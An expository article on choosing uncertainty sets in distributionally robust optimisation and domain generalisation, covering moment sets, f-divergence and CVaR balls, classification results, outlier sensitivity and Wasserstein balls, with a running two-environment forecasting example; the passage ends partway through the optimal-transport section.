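# Choosing the uncertainty set in distributionally robust optimisation and domain generalisation

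## What is an uncertainty set, and what must a good one do?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for making a decision, or training a predictive model, without knowing exactly which probability distribution will govern the outcome. The modeller specifies a set of plausible distributions, called the uncertainty set, and picks the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set. Operations researchers usually call it an ambiguity set, because in the older field of robust optimisation an "uncertainty set" contains possible values of a parameter rather than possible distributions. DRO grew out of statistics, operations research and control theory (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*), and machine-learning researchers now use it for models that must work on data unlike their training data.

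The choice of set determines which distributions the method protects against. A set that is too narrow may leave out the distribution that later arises, while one that is too wide requires hedging against distributions that never occur. Most sets in current use are balls of reweighted data, balls of displaced data, or mixtures of the data's sources. Much of their design responds to the weaknesses of an older family of sets, which fixes only means and variances.

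### Average loss and worst-case loss

The ordinary alternative to DRO is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the decision with the lowest average loss on the training data. For training cases z₁, …, zₙ and a decision t, ERM solves

minimise over t: (1/n) × [loss(t, z₁) + … + loss(t, zₙ)].

The empirical distribution gives each of the n training cases a weight of 1/n. ERM in effect treats it as the target distribution, the distribution of cases to which the decision will be applied.

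We will use one small example throughout. Let z be a number, t a forecast of it, and 2|z − t| the loss. The data come from two training environments, meaning parts of the data that each have their own distribution, such as the records of two hospitals. In environment A, which supplies 80% of the data, every case has z = 0.05. In environment B, which supplies the other 20%, every case has z = 0.45. ERM minimises the average loss, 0.8 × 2|0.05 − t| + 0.2 × 2|0.45 − t|. Raising t from 0.05 by a small step d adds 1.6d to the first term and takes only 0.4d off the second, so ERM chooses t = 0.05. Its loss is 0 on A and 0.8 on B, with a mean of 0.16. If all later cases are like those in B, the loss will be 0.8, five times the training average.

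DRO puts a worst case where ERM has an average. In the form that Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) give in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, the problem is

minimise over t: the maximum, over all distributions Q in U, of E_Q[loss(t, z)],

where U is the uncertainty set and E_Q[…] is the expected value under Q. The inner maximum is the worst-case risk of t. Most authors build U around a nominal distribution, usually the empirical one.

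Rahimian and Mehrotra's review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) places DRO between two older methods according to what U contains. If U contains only the true distribution, the problem is stochastic programming, which assumes that the modeller knows the distribution. If U contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, the worst one puts all its mass on the worst outcome, and the problem becomes robust optimisation, which does not use probabilities. In the example, if U contains only the empirical distribution, the best forecast is ERM's 0.05. If U instead contains every distribution of z on the interval from 0 to 1, the best forecast is 0.5, since no outcome can then be more than 0.5 away. Its loss is 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, and its mean loss on the training data is 0.74, against 0.16 for ERM. Giving up performance on likely targets to guard against targets that do not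 occur is called conservativeness.

### What can change between training and use

In most prediction problems, each case has inputs x, such as a scan, and an outcome y, such as a diagnosis. Their joint distribution is the distribution of x multiplied by the distribution of y given x, and either factor can change. Under covariate shift, only the distribution of x changes. For example, a new hospital may have older patients, but a given scan still implies the same chance of disease. Under conditional shift, the distribution of y given x changes, perhaps because the new hospital applies a different diagnostic rule, so the same scan now goes with a different diagnosis.

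*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) lets the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes change, whereas traditional domain adaptation lets only the distribution of inputs change and holds the conditional distribution of outcomes given inputs fixed. A modeller who has good reason to expect only covariate shift can exclude every distribution with a different conditional, which makes the uncertainty set much smaller. If the conditional distribution changes too, the set offers no guarantee for the shift that occurs.

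Domain generalisation is the task of learning, from several training environments, a model meant for an environment that contributed no training data. A researcher might train on four hospitals and test on a fifth. Several environments tell the modeller more than one pooled sample does, because the differences among them are examples of shift. They don't guarantee that the next difference will look like the earlier ones. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) recall an earlier result that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible without information beyond the training sample. An uncertainty set is therefore always an assumption about which shifts can happen. (The running example has no inputs, so a shift there is just a change in where z falls.)

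### Sampling error and real shift

Researchers use DRO for two purposes, which the literature does not always distinguish. The first is to guard against sampling error. In this case the target distribution is the one that produced the data, but the modeller has seen only n draws from it, so a decision tuned closely to those draws will perform better on them than on new ones. Operations researchers call this the optimiser's curse, and machine learning researchers call it overfitting. The second purpose is to guard against distribution shift, where the target differs from the distribution that produced the data.

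Sampling error and distribution shift call for different sets. Sampling error fades as data accumulate, so a set that guards against it should shrink around the empirical distribution as n grows. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* summarises results that DRO behaves much like ERM with a penalty on the variance of the loss when the radius of a divergence ball (a set of reweighted versions of the data) shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Collecting more records from the old hospitals does not reduce a real difference between them and the new hospital, so a set meant to cover that shift has to keep its size.

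In the running example, if the target is the same 80/20 mix that produced the data, ERM's forecast of 0.05 is right, and with enough data the modeller needs no protection. If the target is B alone, ERM's loss stays at 0.8 however many cases the modeller collects from the old mix.

A theorem showing that DRO limits overfitting can be mistaken for evidence that it handles distribution shift. Li and colleagues observe that most existing guarantees for DRO require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. Such guarantees support using DRO against overfitting, but they don't cover shifts of any substantial size, such as those a model may face at a new hospital.

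Blanchet and colleagues also note that DRO does not address training data that already contain errors or outliers, which is a problem for robust statistics. This contamination occurs before the decision, so the statistician can try to undo it, and the natural formulation looks for the most favourable distribution near the data, whereas DRO looks for the least favourable. Applying DRO to contaminated data may do the opposite of what the user wants, since bad records often have large losses and the worst case gives them more weight.

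### Moment sets

The first uncertainty sets fixed a few moments of the distribution, such as its mean and variance, and allowed everything else to vary. Herbert Scarf introduced the idea in 1958 for the newsvendor problem: a seller orders stock at unit cost c before demand is known, sells at price p, and can recover nothing on unsold items. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean m and standard deviation s of demand. As Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) set out in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, the order with the best worst-case profit has a closed form. Writing η for 1 − c/p, which is high when the margin is high, the order is

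q = m + (s/2) × (2η − 1)/√(η(1 − η)),

except at low values of η, where the best order is zero.

The worst-case demand distribution behind this formula has only two points, which critics have called unrealistic. Das and colleagues answer that only the order quantity matters, and that it is often sensible. With mean and variance both 50, the formula gives about 65 units at η = 0.95, where a normal distribution would give about 62. At η = 0.99 the figures are roughly 85 and 66. Das and colleagues also show that Scarf's order is exactly optimal for one particular demand distribution with a very heavy upper tail, so for high-margin goods the method in effect prepares for rare surges in demand. In their experiments, this helped when they mixed even a little heavy-tailed demand into a standard distribution. A seller whose demand has no such tail would end up with too much stock.

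Real sellers do not know the mean and variance either. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, Delage and Ye (2010) used an uncertainty set that requires the mean to lie in an ellipsoid around the sample mean and puts an upper bound on the covariance. The modeller can choose the ellipsoid's size and the covariance bound so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence, and can often solve the resulting problem by semidefinite programming, a standard kind of convex optimisation. According to Rahimian and Mehrotra, "distributionally robust optimisation" became the dominant name after this paper.

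Moment sets can contain distributions that look nothing like the data, because very different distributions can share the same moments. The data in the running example have mean 0.13 and standard deviation 0.16. A bell curve can have those moments, and so can a distribution with 99% of its mass at 0.13 and 0.5% at each of −1.47 and 1.73, two values far from anything in the data. Blanchet and colleagues point out that collecting more data does not solve this problem. The empirical distribution converges to the true one, but the moment set still contains distributions far from both, even when its tolerances are close to zero. They make an exception for problems whose best decision depends only on means and variances.

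This led researchers in the 2010s to use balls, which are sets that contain all distributions within some distance, the radius, of a nominal one. Kuhn and colleagues stress that the modeller can reduce the radius until only the nominal distribution remains. The distance may be a divergence, which compares the weights that two distributions give to the same cases, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still allows moment sets alongside both kinds of ball, and there may be few alternatives to moment sets when the modeller has only summary statistics.

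### How duality makes the search finite

The inner maximisation in DRO is a search over distributions, and a distribution on an interval has infinitely many values to adjust. Duality replaces this search with one over a few numbers.

For the running example, the simplest moment set contains all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with mean 0.13. If a straight line a + bz never falls below the loss on this interval, the expected loss under any distribution in the set is at most the expected height of the line. This expected height is always a + 0.13b, because the distributions all have the same mean. Each such line therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, and finding the lowest bound means searching over two numbers, a and b.

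For ERM's forecast of 0.05, the loss is 0.1 at z = 0 and 1.9 at z = 1. The best line joins those two points, and its height at z = 0.13 is 0.334. This bound is exact because the set contains a distribution with that expected loss, which puts 87% of its mass at 0 and 13% at 1.

In general, as Kuhn and colleagues describe it, a problem with infinitely many variables and finitely many constraints becomes one with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. In the example, the line must not pass below the loss at any z, which gives one constraint for each z. Because the loss is convex, checking the two ends of the interval is enough. With other losses and other sets, it can be much harder to reduce the constraints to a manageable number, and much of the work on tractability concerns this step.

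The inner problem is now a minimisation, so it merges with the outer one, and the modeller can choose t, a and b together: minimise a + 0.13b subject to a ≥ 2t and a + b ≥ 2(1 − t), with t between 0 and 1. A computer quickly finds the solution, t = 0, with a worst-case risk of 0.26. But t = 0 is a poor forecast. It loses 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B, which is worse than ERM in both environments. The optimisation was exact, but the uncertainty set was unsuitable because it included a distribution with mass only at 0 and 1, although no case in the data lies at either point. Guarding against that distribution moved the forecast to 0.

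For a ball, the main constraint limits the distance from the nominal distribution, and its dual variable is a penalty per unit of distance. The worst case then balances extra loss against that penalty.

### Four tests for a set

In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) give four requirements for an uncertainty set. It should contain the true data-generating distribution with high confidence, exclude pathological distributions that would make the decision too cautious, have parameters that are easy to set from data, and lead to a problem that standard software can solve. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) similarly calls for broad coverage, consistency with the nominal distribution and tractability. Its coverage requirement includes distributions that give probability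 to outcomes the nominal one never produces.

Coverage and exclusion conflict. Li and colleagues bound the error on the target by a sum in which one term falls as the set gets closer to the target and another rises as the set grows. A set can also be large in the wrong directions. The mean-only set above contains distributions at the far ends of the interval but leaves out environment B on its own, because B's mean is 0.45, not 0.13. The set therefore fails on both coverage and exclusion, though it easily meets the requirements for computation and estimation from data.

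To protect against a real shift, the set must contain the likely targets, which need not include the distribution that produced the data. When the target and the training distribution coincide, the modeller can use statistical theory to calculate how large a ball must be to contain the target with, say, 95% confidence, because the training sample is evidence about it. Under a shift, the modeller may have no sample from the target, and then cannot calculate the radius from a single pooled dataset. The information has to come from differences among the training environments, or from knowledge of how the new setting will differ from the old.

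## What does a divergence ball protect against?

A divergence ball contains every distribution you can get by reweighting the nominal distribution's cases by a limited amount. It protects against changes in how common the existing kinds of case are, such as a rise in the share of older patients, but not against kinds of case that the nominal distribution lacks. Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea of a ball around a reference distribution to Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013) and Wang, Glynn and Ye (2016).

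### Changing the weights

Let P be the nominal distribution and Q another distribution. The likelihood ratio L states how many times more probable a case is under Q than under P, so L = 2 means that Q doubles its weight. L is never negative, and its average under P is 1. The f-divergence of Q from P is

D(Q, P) = E_P[f(L)],

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses f(L) = L log L − L + 1, and the chi-square divergence uses f(L) = (L − 1)²/2. Some authors leave out the half in the chi-square case, which doubles the radius of the same ball.

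If P gives an outcome zero probability, no finite L can make that probability positive, so the standard definition excludes every Q that gives the outcome positive probability. When P is the empirical distribution, the ball contains only reweightings of the n training cases. In the running example, these are mixes of the values 0.05 and 0.45. A new hospital where every case has z = 0.46 lies outside the ball at every radius, although its cases are almost the same as those in environment B. An optimal-transport ball can include this hospital because it allows mass to move to new points.

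Suppose a mix changes B's weight from 0.2 to w. Then L is w/0.2 on B and (1 − w)/0.8 on A, and the chi-square divergence is 3.125 × (w − 0.2)². A ball of radius 0.125 therefore lets the weight on B rise to 0.4. The worst-case risk of ERM's forecast, t = 0.05, is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, twice its average loss on the training data.

The best forecast is still 0.05, because raising it by a small step d adds 2d to the loss on A and takes 2d off the loss on B, and A still has 60% of the weight in the worst case. Once the radius passes 9/32, or about 0.28, the ball includes mixes with more than half their weight on B. The best forecast then jumps to 0.25, where the loss is 0.4 in both environments. A larger radius changes nothing, because reweighting has no effect when all losses are equal. The forecast jumps because the loss is an absolute value, and with a squared loss it would move gradually.

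### From weights to a threshold

Finding the worst case means choosing L to maximise E_P[L × loss], subject to E_P[L] = 1 and E_P[f(L)] ≤ ρ, where ρ is the radius. Duality again replaces the constraints with prices. Let η be a price on total weight and λ ≥ 0 a price on divergence. For every L in the ball,

E_P[L × loss] ≤ λρ + η + E_P[L × (loss − η) − λf(L)],

because the right side exceeds the left by λ times the unused part of the radius. The last expectation has no constraint linking one case to another, so one can maximise it separately for each case. Writing f*(s) for the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0, this gives

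worst-case risk = minimum over λ ≥ 0 and η of λρ + η + E_P[λ f*((loss − η)/λ)].

The argument so far shows only that the right side is an upper bound. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong use a result of Shapiro's to show that the two sides are equal. If the loss is convex in the decision, the modeller can choose the decision, λ and η together by solving one convex problem.

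The formula becomes simpler for the Cressie-Read family of divergences, which uses

f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)).

Setting k = 2 gives the chi-square divergence, and letting k approach 1 gives KL. For k above 1, limiting the divergence to ρ is the same as limiting the average of L^k to 1 + k(k − 1)ρ, as *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) sets out. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, then gives an upper bound for every η, and Duchi and Namkoong prove that the lowest of these bounds is exact:

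worst-case risk = minimum over η of η + c × (E_P[(loss − η)₊^k*])^(1/k*).

Here k* = k/(k − 1), c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k), and (x)₊ = max(x, 0). Only losses above the threshold η count, and the power k* gives the largest of them extra influence. Protecting against reweighting is therefore the same as controlling the upper tail of the loss.

For a chi-square ball, the worst-case weight of a case is proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds the threshold η. In the running example, with t = 0.05 and ρ = 0.125, the best threshold is −0.48. The losses on A and B exceed it by 0.48 and 1.28, so the worst case multiplies their weights by 0.75 and 2. At ρ = 2, the threshold reaches 0, which is the loss on A, so the worst case puts all the weight on B.

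### Every subpopulation above a given size

As k grows without limit, k* falls to 1 and the constraint becomes a simple cap on the likelihood ratio. The resulting worst-case risk is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance. At level α, no case may have its weight multiplied by more than 1/α, and the dual is

CVaR = minimum over η of η + (1/α) × E_P[(loss − η)₊].

This worst-case loss equals the largest average loss over any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the nominal distribution. The modeller does not need to know which subpopulations exist or have recorded who belongs to them. The table shows how large each kind of ball must be to contain mixes with more of environment B.

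| Weight on B in the mix | Chi-square radius | KL radius | CVaR level α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.223 | 0.4 |
| 1 (B alone) | 2 | 1.609 | 0.2 |

Duchi and Namkoong show how this can work without group labels. They consider data from several hidden groups with different means but the same noise, and estimate a single centre under squared error. At α = 1 the estimate is the overall mean. As α falls towards 0, it moves to the point that minimises the greatest distance to any group mean, which is also the best estimate for the worst group. They prove a similar result for linear regression. In the running example, the corresponding point is 0.25, halfway between A and B.

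A bound that covers every subpopulation must also cover artificial ones. The worst 20% of cases, for example, are the cases with the largest losses, and they may have nothing else in common. A real minority usually includes some easy cases, so its average loss is lower than the CVaR for a group of its size. The gap depends on how strongly membership in the minority correlates with high loss.

A chi-square ball of radius (1/α − 1)/2 also contains every subpopulation with a share of at least α, and other distributions that exceed the CVaR cap. More generally, the worst-case risk over any divergence ball is the largest in some set of weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. Duchi and Namkoong say, however, that it is hard to connect a ball precisely to a subpopulation size, so a modeller who thinks in terms of minority shares will find the share α easier to interpret than the radius ρ.

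*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) uses CVaR in a more structured model, also because it is interpretable. Anchor regression is a form of linear regression that penalises the part of the prediction error explained by chosen variables, known as anchors. The penalty is usually based on the average square of that part, and the paper uses the CVaR of the square instead. The estimator would remain convex if a chi-square ball or another f-divergence ball replaced CVaR.

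### Small balls and the spread of the loss

For a small chi-square ball, the worst-case risk has an even simpler form:

worst-case risk = average loss + √(2ρ) × standard deviation of the loss.

This follows from writing the extra loss under Q as E_P[(L − 1)(loss − average loss)]. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of the loss times the root mean square of L − 1, which is itself at most √(2ρ). The worst case reaches this limit by shifting each weight in proportion to how far the loss is above or below its average. According to *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026), the formula is exact when none of these weights would have to be negative.

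At t = 0.05 the average loss in the running example is 0.16 and its standard deviation is 0.32. With ρ = 0.125, √(2ρ) is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, as before. The forecast does not move until the radius reaches 9/32 because raising it by d increases the average loss by 1.2d and lowers the standard deviation by 1.6d, which reduces the formula's value only when √(2ρ) is above 0.75.

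Other smooth choices of f give nearly the same result when the ball is small. To first order, the result depends on f only through the factor √(2ρ/f″(1)). *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) finds this factor even when the protected quantity is itself a CVaR. All Cressie-Read divergences have the same curvature at 1, so a modeller using a shrinking ball to guard against sampling error has little reason to prefer one to another. The choice matters for the larger balls needed to guard against a real distribution shift.

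### What the choice of f costs

In large balls, the growth of f at large L matters most, because it limits how much weight a rare case can receive. Sets that allow the same weight on a large minority can therefore differ greatly on rare events. For example, CVaR at level 0.5, the chi-square ball of radius 0.125 and the KL ball of radius 0.105 all let the weight on B rise from 0.2 to a maximum of 0.4. For an event with a probability of one in 10,000, CVaR can at most double that probability. The chi-square ball can raise it to 0.51%, and the KL ball to about 2.3%, more than two hundred times its original value.

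Slow growth therefore makes a ball larger and its worst-case risk harder to estimate. For Cressie-Read divergences with k above 1 and bounded losses, Duchi and Namkoong compare the decision learned from n cases with the best possible decision for a ball around the true data-generating distribution. The gap in worst-case risk shrinks at the rate

n^(−1/max(k*, 2)),

apart from logarithmic factors. For the chi-square case, k = 2, k* is also 2 and the rate is n^(−1/2), the usual rate in statistics. For k = 1.5, k* is 3 and the rate falls to n^(−1/3). Halving the error then takes about eight times as much data, against four times at k = 2. Raising k above 2 does not improve the rate further.

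The rate slows because the dual contains an average of losses raised to the power k*, and when k* is large, a few rare, high losses can determine that average. Duchi and Namkoong use a loss that is zero except with a small probability to prove that no method can achieve a better worst-case rate. They also show that the estimator can reach the usual n^(−1/2) rate on a fixed, well-behaved problem as the sample grows, so the slower rate may not apply to a particular dataset.

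*Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (Li, 2026) extends the analysis to general f. If f(t)/t grows without limit, as it does for CVaR, KL and the chi-square divergence, the number of cases needed to estimate the worst-case risk of a bounded loss does not depend on the nominal distribution, but it can still be large. For KL, Li's bounds grow exponentially in the radius times the range of the loss, divided by the required accuracy.

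If f(t)/t stays bounded, as it does for total variation and the Hellinger distance, no sample size is enough for every nominal distribution. Such a ball can raise the probability of a very rare event to some fixed level, but a modeller cannot tell from a sample that misses the event whether it is very rare or impossible. Li notes that a broader definition of these divergences, which lets Q give weight to outcomes that P rules out, removes the dependence on P. The set then includes cases outside the data, so the worst-case risk no longer depends on whether an event has a tiny probability or none.

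When losses are unbounded, the worst-case risk over a KL ball is finite only if the loss has a moment generating function, which rules out heavy tails. A chi-square ball requires only finite variance, but it can still be very conservative. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) computes the worst-case CVaR over such a ball for heavy-tailed data. As the level moves further into the tail, the worst-case CVaR grows strictly faster than the nominal distribution's CVaR, even on a logarithmic scale.

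A modeller accepts these drawbacks to protect against larger shifts. In a simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 cases and then rotated the true boundary between the two classes. ERM had the lowest average loss when the boundary did not move. Under large rotations the order reversed, and the ball with k = 1.5 did best.

### Training on large datasets

For a fixed decision, the worst-case weights are quick to compute. Under KL, each case's weight is proportional to exp(loss/λ), and a one-dimensional search finds the constant λ at which the divergence equals the radius. The gradient of the worst-case risk is then the weighted average of the individual gradients. But each step uses the whole dataset, whereas a step of ERM needs only a few random cases.

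Finding the worst-case weights within a small batch is a shortcut that underestimates the worst-case risk on average, because a small batch often lacks the hard cases. In the running example, about a third of random batches of five contain no case from B, and at t = 0.05 their worst-case risk is zero.

Solving the dual with randomly sampled cases avoids this bias, but the extra variable λ makes the method unstable for a chi-square ball of fixed radius. Namkoong and Duchi found in 2016 that it failed to converge in practice, according to *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020). Namkoong and Duchi proposed updating the decision and the case weights in turn instead. The upper bound on the computation this needs grows with the radius times the number of training cases, n. The alternative is efficient when the radius shrinks as 1/n, but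 a real shift calls for a fixed radius, and the bound is then worse than the one for using the full dataset at every step.

Levy and colleagues show that the bias from small batches is manageable. For CVaR, it falls at least as fast as 1/√(αm), where m is the batch size. With suitable batches, the number of gradient computations needed to reach an error ε does not depend on the number of training cases or parameters. It grows as 1/(αε²) for CVaR and as ρ/ε³ for a chi-square ball. These guarantees require convex losses, so they do not cover most neural networks trained end to end.

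In experiments with linear models for digit recognition and for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than full-dataset methods. The bias was negligible even with batches of 10. A second method, which removes the bias by combining batches of different sizes, has better theoretical guarantees but did worse in practice because its gradients were noisier.

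### Why classification is different

The loss that matters when a classifier is used is usually the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove that, for this loss, the worst-case expected loss over a divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate does.

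The argument is short. With only two possible losses, the worst case moves as much weight as it can from right predictions to wrong ones. How much it can move depends on the total share of wrong predictions and on nothing else about them. For a chi-square ball, an error rate of R becomes

R + √(2ρR(1 − R)),

up to a maximum of 1. With ρ = 0.125, an error rate of 10% becomes 25% and one of 20% becomes 40%. Suppose that one classifier makes all its errors in a single hospital and another spreads the same number evenly. Both have a worst-case error of 25%, although the first is clearly riskier if that hospital's share of patients grows. Choosing a model by its worst-case 0-1 loss thus amounts to choosing it by ordinary error. The two criteria differ only once the worst-case error reaches 100%, where the robust criterion can no longer rank classifiers at all.

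Because the 0-1 loss is hard to minimise, researchers usually train with a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues' second theorem covers common substitutes and assumes a differentiable f, full knowledge of the training distribution, and a model class that includes every classifier. Under these conditions, the robust classifier makes the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for the training distribution, at least wherever the worst-case distribution puts weight.

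Their third theorem drops the last two assumptions, for models with a single numerical output. Any point where robust training can stop is also a point where ERM can stop with a steeper loss, one that penalises large errors more heavily. Under a mild condition that always holds for KL, steepening a standard convex classification loss gives another standard convex classification loss. Robust training therefore optimises for accuracy on the training distribution, as ERM does.

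These results do not rule out a difference in practice. With a limited model, such as a linear one, two substitute losses can lead to different classifiers, and the one from robust training may do better on a minority. Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on fixed image features of mostly handwritten digits and tested them on typewritten digits. When 10% of the training images were typewritten, a chi-square ball of radius 50 cut the error from 2.1% to 0.61%. With no typewritten training images, the error fell only from 17.35% to 16.78%, as expected of a method that can only reweight its data. At that radius, every classifier with an error rate above about 1% has a worst-case 0-1 error of 100%, so the benefit cannot have come from the guarantee on 0-1 error.

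The theorems also matter less for regression, where models are usually trained and evaluated with the same loss. A steeper loss can then give real protection on the loss the modeller cares about.

Hu and colleagues attribute the failure in classification to letting each case be reweighted separately. They propose reweighting all cases in a category by the same factor, which is close to group DRO. Suppose the two classifiers above are tested on two hospitals, one with 80% of the patients and the other with 20%, and the first classifier's errors all occur at the smaller hospital. With a radius of 0.125, their worst-case errors now differ, at 20% for the first classifier and 10% for the second.

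They compared the methods on eight datasets, using the classes as categories and KL balls of radius 0.5. Reweighting cases individually raised ordinary error on all eight. Reweighting whole classes gave a lower error than ERM on seven under the worst-case change in class proportions. On a letter-recognition task, this worst-case error fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. The comparison favours the class-based method because the test used the same uncertainty set as its training. It shows that the method achieves its stated aim, but not whether real shifts are changes in class proportions.

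### One bad record

The steeper loss also makes robust training sensitive to outliers, because a divergence ball does not separate mistyped records from rare but genuine cases. Hu and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity may explain why separate reweighting performed poorly in their experiments, and they warn users to check regression data for outliers before applying the method.

In the running example, one wrong record can roughly double the worst-case risk. Suppose the data contain 10,000 cases, and someone has entered one case from B as 45 instead of 0.45. With the chi-square ball of radius 0.125, the worst-case risk at t = 0.05 rises from 0.32 to about 0.65. The error also reduces the protection for B, whose weight in the worst case falls from 0.4 to about 0.27. The radius must now exceed about 2.24, rather than 0.28, before the forecast starts to move. CVaR at level 0.5 rises only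 from 0.32 to 0.34, because it can at most double the weight of the bad record.

One remedy is to discard a small fraction of the largest losses before computing the worst case. This would remove the mistyped record, but also any real minority of the same size with equally high losses. The modeller therefore has to assume that the subpopulations worth protecting are larger than the share of bad data.

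Another remedy is to use the most favourable distribution in the ball instead of the worst one, as in a framework by Jiang and Xie (2024). *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* notes that, for a chi-square ball, this means subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average loss instead of adding it. High losses then count for less, so the method gives up the protection of hard cases that motivated the ball.

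### Changing which distributions the ball contains

An ordinary divergence ball allows conditional shift. If 10% of patients with a certain scan have a disease, a chi-square ball of radius 0.125 around these patients includes distributions in which 25% of them have it. A modeller who expects only covariate shift can exclude such distributions by requiring L to depend on x alone. All patients with the same scan are then reweighted by the same factor, so the worst case depends on the average loss for each scan, and an unlucky outcome or a wrong label no longer receives extra weight by itself.

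The drawback is that the modeller must estimate the average loss at each input. Most datasets contain only one outcome for any exact input, so the modeller has to assume that similar inputs have similar average losses. The restriction is also most useful for less flexible models. A model flexible enough to make the best prediction at every input needs no reweighting under pure covariate shift, because the best prediction for each input stays the same.

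A second modification addresses continuous data. The empirical distribution consists of separate points, so a divergence ball around it never contains a continuous distribution, not even the one that generated the data. In *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) explain that small balls can still give valid bounds on the loss, because the spread term makes up for sampling error. Such bounds usually require limits on the complexity of the collection of possible losses.

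Liu and colleagues aim for guarantees that need fewer such limits. They require the probability that the predicted cost falls below the true cost for some decision to shrink exponentially as data accumulate. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, a KL ball is the smallest closed, convex set that achieves a given rate of decay. With infinitely many outcomes it can fail, as they show with a counterexample in which the loss is continuous.

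They combine KL with a distance that allows small movements of mass, either the Wasserstein distance or the related Lévy-Prokhorov distance. The resulting smoothed ball can include continuous distributions near the data. They prove that this ball achieves the guarantee with very few assumptions on the loss, and that the problem is no harder to solve than DRO with an f-divergence or Wasserstein ball. The guarantee covers only sampling error. If the new hospital's cases differ from the old ones by more than the smoothing allows, the set must permit larger movements of mass.

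## What does an optimal-transport ball protect against?

An optimal-transport ball contains every distribution you can reach by moving the nominal distribution's mass at a limited average transport cost. It protects against changes in the cases themselves, such as scans from a brighter machine or readings that all run slightly high. It can therefore include the distribution of the hospital in the running example where every case has z = 0.46, which no divergence ball contains.

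### The cost of moving a distribution

Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare the two distributions to piles of dirt, one of which has to be reshaped into the other. A coupling, or transport plan, states how much mass goes from each place z′ in the nominal distribution P to each place z in the new distribution Q. Formally, it is a joint distribution π of z and z′ whose marginals are Q and P. The ground cost c(z, z′) is the price of moving one unit of mass from z′ to z, and the transport distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

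W(Q, P) = minimum over couplings π of E_π[c(z, z′)].

If the ground cost is a distance, such as |z − z′|, the optimal-transport cost is the type-1 Wasserstein distance. The type-p distance uses the p-th power of the distance as the ground cost and takes the p-th root of the resulting optimal-transport cost. The type-∞ distance is the farthest that any mass moves under the plan that minimises this maximum.

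Changing the training data to environment B alone moves 80% of the mass by 0.4, so the type-1 distance is 0.32. The hospital at 0.46 is nearly the same target as environment B, and its distance from the data is also nearly the same, at 0.8 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.33.

### Replacing each case with its worst neighbour

Duality again turns the search over distributions into a search over a price. Take any Q in a ball of radius r, and let π be the cheapest plan for reaching it. The average moving cost under π is at most r, so for any price λ ≥ 0,

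E_Q[loss(z)] ≤ λr + E_π[loss(z) − λc(z, z′)].

Each training case zᵢ sends its mass of 1/n to one or more places. The average of loss(z) − λc(z, zᵢ) over those places cannot exceed its largest value anywhere. This gives an upper bound for every λ, and the lowest of these bounds is

minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λr + (1/n) × the sum over i of max over z of [loss(z) − λc(z, zᵢ)].

ERM averages the loss over the training cases. The dual instead moves each case to the point where the loss minus a penalty for moving is largest, then averages those penalised losses.

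Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the bound equals the worst-case risk for type-1 balls around the empirical distribution when the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) proves this equality for every finite order p, any nominal distribution and much more general kinds of outcome. In one application, an operator switches a system on and off, and each outcome is a sequence of arrival times.

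In the running example, let z range over the whole line, and take t = 0.05 and r = 0.1. Moving a case away from the forecast adds 2 to its loss per unit of distance, while the penalty is λ per unit. If λ is below 2, the loss minus the penalty grows without limit as a case moves further, so the bound is infinite. If λ is 2 or more, no move adds more loss than penalty, so each case contributes its original loss. The bound is therefore smallest at λ = 2, and the worst-case risk is 2 × 0.1 + 0.16 = 0.36.

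### What the worst case looks like

Several distributions reach 0.36. In one, every case rises by 0.1. In another, a quarter of the data moves from A to B, which raises B's share to 45%. In a third, 1% of the data moves ten units. As the second example shows, reweighting is one kind of transport, and the amount of transport it requires depends on how far apart the groups are.

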